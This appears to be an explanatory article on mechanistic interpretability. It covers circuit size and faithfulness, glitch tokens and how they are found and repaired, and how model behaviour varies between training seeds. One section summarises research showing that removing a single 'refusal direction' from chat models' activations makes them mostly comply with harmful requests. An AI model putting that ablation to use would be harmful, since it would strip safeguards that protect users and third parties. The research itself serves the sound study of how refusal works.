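# Model behaviours with no compact mechanism and the limits of explanation

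## What it means for a model behaviour to have a compact mechanism

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it automatically, so the people who build it do not specify how it works and usually do not know. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining and altering the network's internal computation. Researchers in this field look for compact mechanisms, which are parts of the network, or rules about it, that can be described much more briefly than the whole network and that reproduce most of a behaviour.

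Some behaviours seem to have no compact mechanism. A single odd word, called a glitch token, can make a model produce nonsense. A model can pick up another model's preference from lists of numbers unrelated to that preference, an effect called subliminal learning. Two models that differ only in their random starting values can answer the same question differently. Researchers often describe such behaviours as accidents of training or as diffuse, meaning that they come from many small contributions, none of which matters much alone. These are different claims, since a behaviour can be an accident without being diffuse.

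### The parts of a language model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often words or parts of words. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to that vector in two steps:

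x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can also add a vector to it. A vector that shifts the model's behaviour when added is called a steering vector.

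A model's weights are its adjustable numbers. Initialization gives them random values, and training then changes them step by step so that the predicted probabilities fit real text better. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition, so that the layer uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

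### Three sources of randomness

The random seed of a training run is a number that fixes its random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that the results of fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, varied substantially from seed to seed, and that starting weights and data order both contributed to the variation. Language models can even retain recognisable traces of their seed.

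Sampling adds randomness when a trained model runs. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same model can answer the same prompt in several ways. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this source of randomness.

In floating-point arithmetic, computers keep only a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format. If the two small numbers are added first, the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If 1 comes earlier, each small number is rounded away and the total is exactly 1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors split up their sums differently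 for different batch sizes, so a model's reply to one user can depend on how many others are sending requests at that moment.

Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format. In one case where two runs diverged, one run gave the tokens "have" and "know" probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, close enough for rounding to change which ranked first. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on identical hardware and similarly concluded that whether a token flips depends mainly on the gap between the top two logits, relative to how much rounding changes that gap.

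Sampling and run-time rounding don't change a model's weights, and more runs or higher numerical precision will average out or shrink most of their effects. A quirk that comes from the training seed is in the weights, so it returns every time even though its origin is accidental. Perfect repeatability is therefore not evidence that there is a reason for a behaviour.

### Length and share

Whether a mechanism is compact depends on how long the explanation is and how much of the behaviour it reproduces. It is easy to satisfy one criterion alone. A printout of all the weights reproduces all of the behaviour but is too long to explain anything, while "the model predicts likely words" is short but reproduces almost none of the behaviour.

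Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put the two on one scale with an idea from information theory, the minimum description length:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections that someone with the explanation would still need to work out the model's actual behaviour. Under the paper's criterion, the best explanation is the least complex one that meets a minimum level of faithfulness that the interpreter chooses, rather than simply the one that minimises the sum.

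For circuits there is a standard way to measure the share. A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that together produce a behaviour. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it, for instance by replacing those parts of the computation with the values they take on an altered prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

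f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated and m is a difference between two logits. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Here m would be the lead of "Mary" over "John". If the whole network gives a lead of 4, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 3.4, the circuit recovers 85% of the behaviour.

How large a circuit must be depends heavily on the share of the behaviour it must account for. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured this on the Mary-and-John task in two further-trained copies of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model whose computation has 32,491 connections, or edges, at this level of detail. One copy had ordinary further training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses embeddings altered in the way that most worsens the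 model's performance.

| Share recovered | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so each figure is the first size tested that was large enough. Even so, the ordinary model's mechanism is fairly compact at the 85% threshold, where the circuit uses about 3% of the edges, but hardly compact at 95%, where it uses half the network. Both copies do the task almost perfectly (above 99%). Whether a behaviour has a compact mechanism therefore depends on the model and the threshold, and a claim about compactness is incomplete if it leaves out the threshold.

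Much smaller circuits exist in models built to have them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. One of these models closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double, by means of 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer detects the opening quote and its type, and a later attention step copies the type to the place where the string ends. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. (The nodes here are single neurons and channels, finer units than Elimadi's, so the edge counts are not comparable.)

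Length matters in practice because a short mechanism can be tested exhaustively. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that a 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test one by one, whereas a 400-edge circuit has 2^400. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) measures length as the computation needed to check a proof that a small transformer reaches a certain accuracy at finding the largest of several numbers. Understanding the model made the proofs shorter, but the accumulation of errors with no structure to exploit made it hard to shorten them further.

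A description can be short and account for a large share of a model's behaviour without explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a zip file also compresses data, but it is not obvious that having it helps anyone understand the data better. Similarly, a training script and its seed are a very short description of a model, and running the script reproduces nearly everything the model does, but the reader learns nothing about how the model does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that an explanation match the network's intermediate steps, not just its outputs.

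### Refusal and the single direction

The best-known candidate for a compact mechanism in large models is for refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each they found one direction in the residual stream that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it made the models mostly comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Each direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, far fewer than the model's billions of weights, but it does not explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

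Later work has complicated this picture without overturning it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked beyond safety to 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or exceed the model's abilities. The categories had clearly different directions, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused requests, including harmless ones. The
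 manner of refusal did differ, from moral objections to terse confusion. When the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the non-safety requests.

All three models in that experiment had 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may differ. On this evidence, the single direction is a good short explanation of whether a model refuses a dangerous request. It explains much less of refusal in the wider sense, and it doesn't explain how refusals are worded. Here too, how much the direction explains depends on what counts as the behaviour.

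### Three questions in one phrase

The claim that a behaviour has "no compact mechanism" can mean at least three things. It may be about which part of the network produces the behaviour, why the behaviour has this content and not another, or whether the explanation holds for a model trained from another seed.

Refusal does well on location, content and transfer. It corresponds, to a good approximation, to a direction in the model's activations. Its content is explained by developers fine-tuning chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in every model they tried, although they had to find it separately in each one.

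The answers can also differ, and the simplest demonstration uses untrained models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which output token ranked first for each sequence. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and no bias, each token should rank first about 0.002% of the time. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and seed 42, token 23062 ranked first for 6.35% of the longest sequences. With seed 43, the most frequent top token was 20694, at 10.2%. Both models had the same embeddings, so the difference came from the random weights in the layers between input and output.

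Li and colleagues can explain how a favourite token arises. The MLPs apply a function that treats positive and negative inputs unequally, which pushes the vectors for all inputs towards one shared direction. Attention, which at this stage is close to averaging, strengthens the shared part and cancels much of the rest. A token whose vector lies along that direction then gets a high logit from almost any input. Testing the components separately supports this account. Layers with only attention showed no preference, layers with only MLPs showed a clear one, and the full model showed the strongest. Across 100 random initializations of a smaller model, the token best aligned with the shared direction was the favourite 76% of the time.

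The location question therefore has a clear answer. One can follow the arithmetic from the starting weights to the winning logit, but token 23062 became the favourite only because of how the random numbers came out, not because of anything about the token itself. The answer on transfer is mixed, because the account of the shared direction carries over to seed 43 but the direction itself does not. The strength of the effect also varies between models, and in a small model of the LLaMA-2 type the favourite token won less than 0.1% of the time.

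Trained networks can show the same split. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of how a small trained network adds numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. Each neuron learns a wave of a single frequency, and the neurons' combined output favours the right sum. A neuron's frequency depends on its starting values, because the frequency with the best combination of initial strength and alignment comes to dominate during training. This is a short answer to the content question, but it traces the frequency back only as far as the randomly drawn starting values.

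## Glitch tokens and what an untrained embedding does

Most glitch tokens were rare or absent in the text the model trained on. A model asked to repeat one may produce an unrelated word, an insult or nothing at all. Researchers can explain why these tokens exist and can find and repair most of them, but they can say much less about why a particular token leads to a particular wrong word.

### Discovery

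Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the phenomenon while working on something else. They were sorting the 50,257 tokens shared by GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, into groups with similar embeddings. To see what each group had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (Many tokens begin with a space, which is part of the token.)

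When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 produced "You're a jerk" for "StreamerBot", and for " guiActiveUn" it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. The temperature was 0, so decoding was greedy and each prompt should have had only one answer. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several candidate tokens had almost equal logits and that rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

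They then asked the model to repeat each token in the vocabulary. After two rounds of screening, 374 problem tokens remained. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly word fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT returned as "sovereignty".

The problem also occurred in models not built for chat. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three older models a few examples of copying and then a string to copy. GPT-2 Small copied 18 of 85 anomalous tokens, GPT-J copied 17, and GPT-2 XL copied 43. The same models copied ordinary words and nonsense strings correctly at least 82% of the time.

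### How a token misses its training

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers build it before they train the model, often from text that differs from the model's training data. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Any string that is common enough in the tokenizer's text therefore gets its own token, whether or not it is a useful word.

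Some Reddit usernames got tokens this way. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that the token " davidjl" comes from the user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards, one number per post. Developers could plausibly remove posts like these when they filter the text used to train the model itself. If they did, the username would stay in the vocabulary but rarely or never appear in the model's training text.

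Byte-pair encoding also keeps intermediate tokens in the vocabulary after longer ones have replaced them. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" (number 42,089) was an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan" (number 42,090). The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name appears, so the shorter one hardly ever occurs in training, even if the name does.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens in a wide range of open models. Several of these models share a tokenizer but were trained on different data, so comparing how many such tokens each one has gives a rough test of the mismatch explanation.

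| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the model's training dataset, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data and has almost 18 times as many. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data would produce this pattern.

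### What training does to an absent token

Each token has an input embedding, the vector that enters the network, and an output embedding, the vector that determines its logit. Training affects the two differently.

An input embedding gets a learning signal only on steps where its token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the embedding keeps its random starting values, except for the effect of weight decay. Weight decay is a common training rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step:

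e ← (1 − ηλ) e

Here e is the embedding, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the embedding by 0.99999. After 100,000 steps the remaining fraction of its length is

(1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. After 500,000 steps it would be less than 1%. Real training runs usually lower the learning rate as they go, which slows the shrinkage, and some developers don't apply weight decay to embeddings at all. In either case the vector gets shorter without turning. It still points in the direction that the random initialization gave it.

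In GPT-J, a token's embedding lies on average about 1.003 from the centre of all the embeddings, according to Rumbelow and Watkins. The embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from it, as expected if it started small and hardly moved while the others spread out.

Output embeddings change even when their token is absent, because every prediction involves a score for every token. Let h be the model's final vector at some position, wᵢ the output embedding of token i and pᵢ the probability that the model gives it. In ordinary gradient descent, one prediction changes wᵢ as follows:

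wᵢ ← wᵢ − η (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where yᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct next token and 0 if it is not. When the token is correct, wᵢ moves towards h and its logit rises. When it is not, wᵢ moves slightly away from h and its logit falls.

Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and at first gives each a probability of 0.00002. In a batch of 500,000 predictions, the downward pushes on one token add up to 10 full-strength ones. A token of average frequency is also the correct answer 10 times in that batch, so the upward pushes roughly cancel the downward ones. A token absent from the training data gets only the downward pushes. Since these are nearly the same for all absent tokens, Land and Bartolo expected the output embeddings of absent tokens to end up pointing in a similar direction, and used this to find such tokens.

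A glitch token's input embedding therefore carries no learned meaning, and its output embedding gives it a very low logit even when repeating it would be correct.

GPT-2 is a special case because it uses the same vectors for input and output (tied embeddings). A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed out that the pressure to keep an absent token's logit low therefore shapes the shared vector, which changes the input embedding as a by-product. This is why results from GPT-2's embeddings may not carry over to models with separate ones. Tied embeddings don't fully explain where glitch tokens lie, since these tokens are unusually close to the centre in GPT-2 Small and unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL, and both models have tied embeddings.

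### Detection

The simplest way to find glitch tokens is to test the whole vocabulary, but this is slow. Faster methods first pick out suspicious tokens and then test only those.

Land and Bartolo first look for candidate glitch tokens using only the model's weights. In models with separate input and output embeddings, they look for short input embeddings. In models with tied embeddings, they average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose embeddings point in a similar direction. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% throughout these tests. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

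OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their measures with how often each token occurred in it. The two were strongly correlated across the whole range of frequencies. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo, 191 met the criterion, and 175 of those (92%) were in the 2% that their measures had ranked most suspicious. Checking the embeddings therefore finds nearly all the tokens that are glitchy because they are under-trained.

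*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested a random 10% of a model's tokens and recorded the attention and MLP activity that each one caused. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these records, used it to flag other tokens and checked every flagged token with a repetition test. On five models the method found 64.47% of the glitch tokens, compared with 26.52% for an earlier method that looked for clusters of embeddings. It took 89 minutes on average, while an exhaustive search took almost 27 hours. Its precision was necessarily 100%, because the repetition test discards every false alarm.

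In the recordings from Llama 2 7B, a chat model with 32 layers, the difference between glitch tokens and normal tokens was larger from about layer 19 onwards. Zhang and colleagues infer that a disturbance that does little harm at first grows as it passes through the network.

*GlitchMiner*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses the model's uncertainty as its guide. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, measured uncertainty as entropy:

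H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and H is high when the probability is spread over many of them. The method starts from one token, estimates from the gradient which of its 32 nearest neighbours would raise the entropy most, tests the best 8 and continues from there. Among the first 1,000 tokens it proposed, an average of 612.0 were real glitch tokens, against 553.9 for Land and Bartolo's method. It found more than their method on Llama 2 7B (319 against 100) but fewer on Llama 3.1 8B (568 against 664).

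Glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones in all ten models that Wu and colleagues tested. This fits the 2023 guess that near-ties between tokens made answers change at temperature 0.

Counts of glitch tokens from different studies are not comparable because the definitions differ so much. Zhang and colleagues counted every token that the chat version of Llama 2 7B failed to repeat exactly, and found 6,425, a fifth of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested 639 tokens in Llama 2 7B and confirmed 20 as glitch tokens. A token can fail Zhang and colleagues' looser test for reasons unrelated to an untrained embedding, such as the model correcting a word fragment to the full word.

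### The same vocabulary in different models

Two models with the same tokenizer and training data can have different glitch tokens, which suggests that the data alone doesn't determine which tokens are faulty. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, compared seven models and found 7,895 glitch tokens in total. The 7-billion and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same tokenizer and training data, shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of 33.56%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also have the same tokenizer, shared 1,827, or 65.04%.

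The symptoms also varied by model. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, 72% of its answers were strings of random characters. For the smaller Llama 2, the figure was 30%, and almost as many of its failures were slight misspellings.

The low overlap suggests that much depends on the individual model, but it does not show that random initialization is responsible, because the two Llama 2 models differ in size as well as in their starting weights. The definition was also broad. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length, and models of different sizes may differ in how well they spell and count. Land and Bartolo used a stricter test and also found large differences within a family. Of the 5,117 tokens tested in each model, they confirmed 3,161 in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B.

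### Repair and the state of current models

Glitch tokens are still common. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested the full vocabularies of ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, which came out in 2026 or shortly before. Under the same broad definition that Li, Liu and colleagues used, between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens failed. Between 15% and 29% of these failures were only in counting characters, so the share of seriously faulty tokens is smaller. For closed models there are only individual reports, including some that Tang and colleagues cite for GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Reasoning models are also affected. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which DeepSeek's models took the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

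Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens without changing the model. The same text can usually be divided into tokens in several ways, so they replace the faulty token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. In one of their examples, the single glitch token "fortawesome" led a model to describe a game about building forts. When a space was added in the middle, the text became two normal tokens, and the model correctly described a library of icons.

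A cruder repair is to delete the merge rules that create glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models. It repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but made the overall rate worse, because other tokens depend on the same rules. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8 but also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". *GlitchPatch* therefore leaves the tokenizer unchanged and searches for a separate replacement for each glitch token.

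On average, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens and cut the glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%, without harming normal tokens. On practical tasks such as copying text and completing names in code, accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The best earlier method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 70.73% of glitch tokens. *GlitchProber* also has a repair function, which adjusts the activity of neurons in the later layers. Zhang and colleagues reported that it repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens, but it repaired only 24.63% in Tang and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different models and definitions of a glitch.

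*GlitchPatch* changes neither the text nor the weights, yet most failures disappear when the input bypasses one embedding. The rest of the network must therefore be able to handle the string. Shorter tokens may also make spelling and counting easier, which would inflate the result, but the repair rate was still 82.2% for failures to repeat a token. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 cannot be repaired this way because they are single bytes or other short units that cannot be divided into normal tokens.

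### Why one wrong word and not another

The account so far explains why the model fails on " SolidGoldMagikarp", but not why ChatGPT answered "distribute" rather than some other word. A later review of the discovery, in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, says training left such tokens mapped to "more or less random features". If so, the wrong word depends on which learned concepts the random embedding happens to resemble.

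*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (janus and Pressman, 2023) provides the best evidence on the choice of word. OpenAI had made several instruction-following models by fine-tuning earlier base models. The paper compares the probabilities these models gave to the first part of their answer when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

| Model | "dis" (as in "disperse") | "dist" (as in "distribute") |
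|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base model) | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned from it) | 99.99% | below 0.001% |
| text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned from it) | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| davinci (an unrelated base model) | 0.04% | 0.003% |

Both wrong words were already likely in the base model, and each fine-tuned model came to produce one of them. ChatGPT, which comes from the same base model, also produced "distribute". The wrong word is therefore stable enough to help identify a fine-tuned model's base model, although the method failed for two fine-tuned models, which matched none of the available base models.

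This moves the question back to the base model. janus and Pressman conjecture that the word depends on where the random initialization placed the token's embedding. Their data are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the base models they compared differed in more than their starting weights.

Some wrong answers may arise because the token had a little training instead of none. " TheNitromeFan" came back as "182", and " Smartstocks" at one point came back as "406". Both are usernames from the counting forum, and if a few of the forum's posts survived the filtering, the training data would have included these names next to numbers. Willison reported that GPT-4 returned "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" for " davidjl", all of which share letters with the original. But this doesn't explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp", a name from the same forum, came back as "distribute", which has no apparent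 connection to counting.

Rumbelow and Watkins also estimated that about 15% of the thousands of replies they collected from one GPT-3 model contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that is not itself a glitch token. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this pattern, which remains unexplained. It resembles the way untrained transformers rank certain tokens first for many unrelated inputs, but Rumbelow and Watkins could not look for a cause because GPT-3's embeddings were not public.

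An early attempt to derive the wrong word from the weights used GPT-2 Small. If the model's final vector points along token i's own output embedding, then token j gets a logit proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ. For some glitch tokens this product is larger for another token than for the token itself, so a direct attempt to produce the glitch token should produce the other one. The predicted token was " pione", the beginning of "pioneer". GPT-2 Small failed to produce the glitch tokens, as predicted, but it did not produce " pione" in their place.

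None of these studies traces a glitch token through a model's layers to a particular wrong word. This should be possible with access to the weights, and would show which learned features the untrained embedding activates. Testing whether the random initialization determines the word would also require training the same model on the same data from several seeds and giving each copy the same glitch tokens.

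## How a model's behaviour changes when only the random seed changes

Researchers train the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, to find out how much of a model's behaviour comes from its random initialization. The resulting models usually reach almost the same average scores, but they differ more in their individual answers, and sometimes differ greatly on inputs unlike their training data.

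### What a seed changes

A seed can determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) explains that it can also determine which units are disabled by dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Researchers can change only the starting weights, only the data order, or both.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares all three options, with five training runs of a 300-million-weight model for each. It measures how much the final loss, the average error in predicting the next token, varies between runs.

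| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.0076 |
| Data order | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two sources of randomness had independent effects, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured value is lower. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the result agrees with earlier work in which a small disturbance was enough to produce most of the variation between runs. Training seems to magnify small differences wherever they come from.

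Starting weights and data order may still affect a model's text differently. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 billion weights on identical data and used a classifier to identify which of three models had written a text. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, the classifier was right 46.1% of the time, and a simpler one that only counted tokens was right 44.5% of the time. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 39.9% and 38.0%. Data order had a stronger effect than starting weights on how often the models used particular words.

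These differences are too small to notice in ordinary use. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the three models with different seeds scored between 51.4% and 52.2%.

### The PolyPythias models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released a large set of models for studying the effects of seeds. The set extends Pythia, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. It has five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten training runs per size. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, so researchers can compare the models throughout training as well as at the end.

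Each PolyPythias seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. It also changes how the software packs documents into training sequences, so two runs use the same documents but not the same sequences. The suite therefore can't show whether a difference between runs comes from the starting weights or the data.

Average accuracy was similar across seeds for nearly all runs. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

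κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Agreement with the seed-0 model peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. These small models get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement is probably between different wrong guesses. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models at first chose the same wrong answers, so the early peak may also be misleading.

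Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, were clear outliers. Both had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. To see when they went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states based on summary statistics of the weights. The eight normal runs of that size went through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped a state and later fell back to an earlier one. The outliers departed from the normal sequence long before their test scores dropped.

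The method would be more useful as a warning if it worked early in training, but it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. It also describes how the weights changed in the failed runs without explaining why only seeds 3 and 4 failed.

### Seed noise in recent experiments

Variation between seeds can hide the effect of a new training method or be mistaken for one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial bracket sequences before they train on text. Across three seeds, the average score of the ordinary models ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, and the bracket training added 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the ordinary models' scores differed by up to 1.6 points, and the measured effect of the bracket training ranged from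 −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded either that the training helped grammar or that it harmed it.

Fine-tuning can be noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats a LoRA fine-tuning run with different seeds, which change the random starting values of the A matrix and the order of the data. The test had 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone gave an uncertainty of about ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The usual error bar leaves out this variation because it is calculated for a fixed model.

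### Measuring divergence token by token

Test scores and answers show only part of a model's output. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models give to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log (p(s) / q(s))

The sum runs over every possible next token s, and p and q are the probabilities from two models with different seeds. The result is 0 if the models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the other gives them 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

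0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.09

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds for each model size and averaged this over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. They found four phases.

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little; all tokens are about equally probable |
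| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models | How to use longer contexts |

The models move further from each other after step 256 even though their predictions keep improving. Around step 256, every model predicts common words whatever the context, so the models are alike and all quite inaccurate. Later, their errors are smaller but differ from model to model, so the models are closer to the real distribution of text but less like each other.

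Larger models trained with different seeds became similar again faster. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started, so more training did not bring them to a shared solution. All the models had at most 410 million weights, so it is unclear how close much larger ones would get.

The divergence also depended on the token being predicted. Models from different seeds ended up with similar predictions for common tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start. The result for rare tokens fits the account of glitch tokens, in which a lack of training leaves the random starting values in place. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured how models predict rare tokens, not how they respond to rare tokens in the input.

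### Same training score, different rule

More than one rule often fits the training data. Models that learn different rules will then score equally well on similar data, and the difference appears only on inputs where the rules give different outputs.

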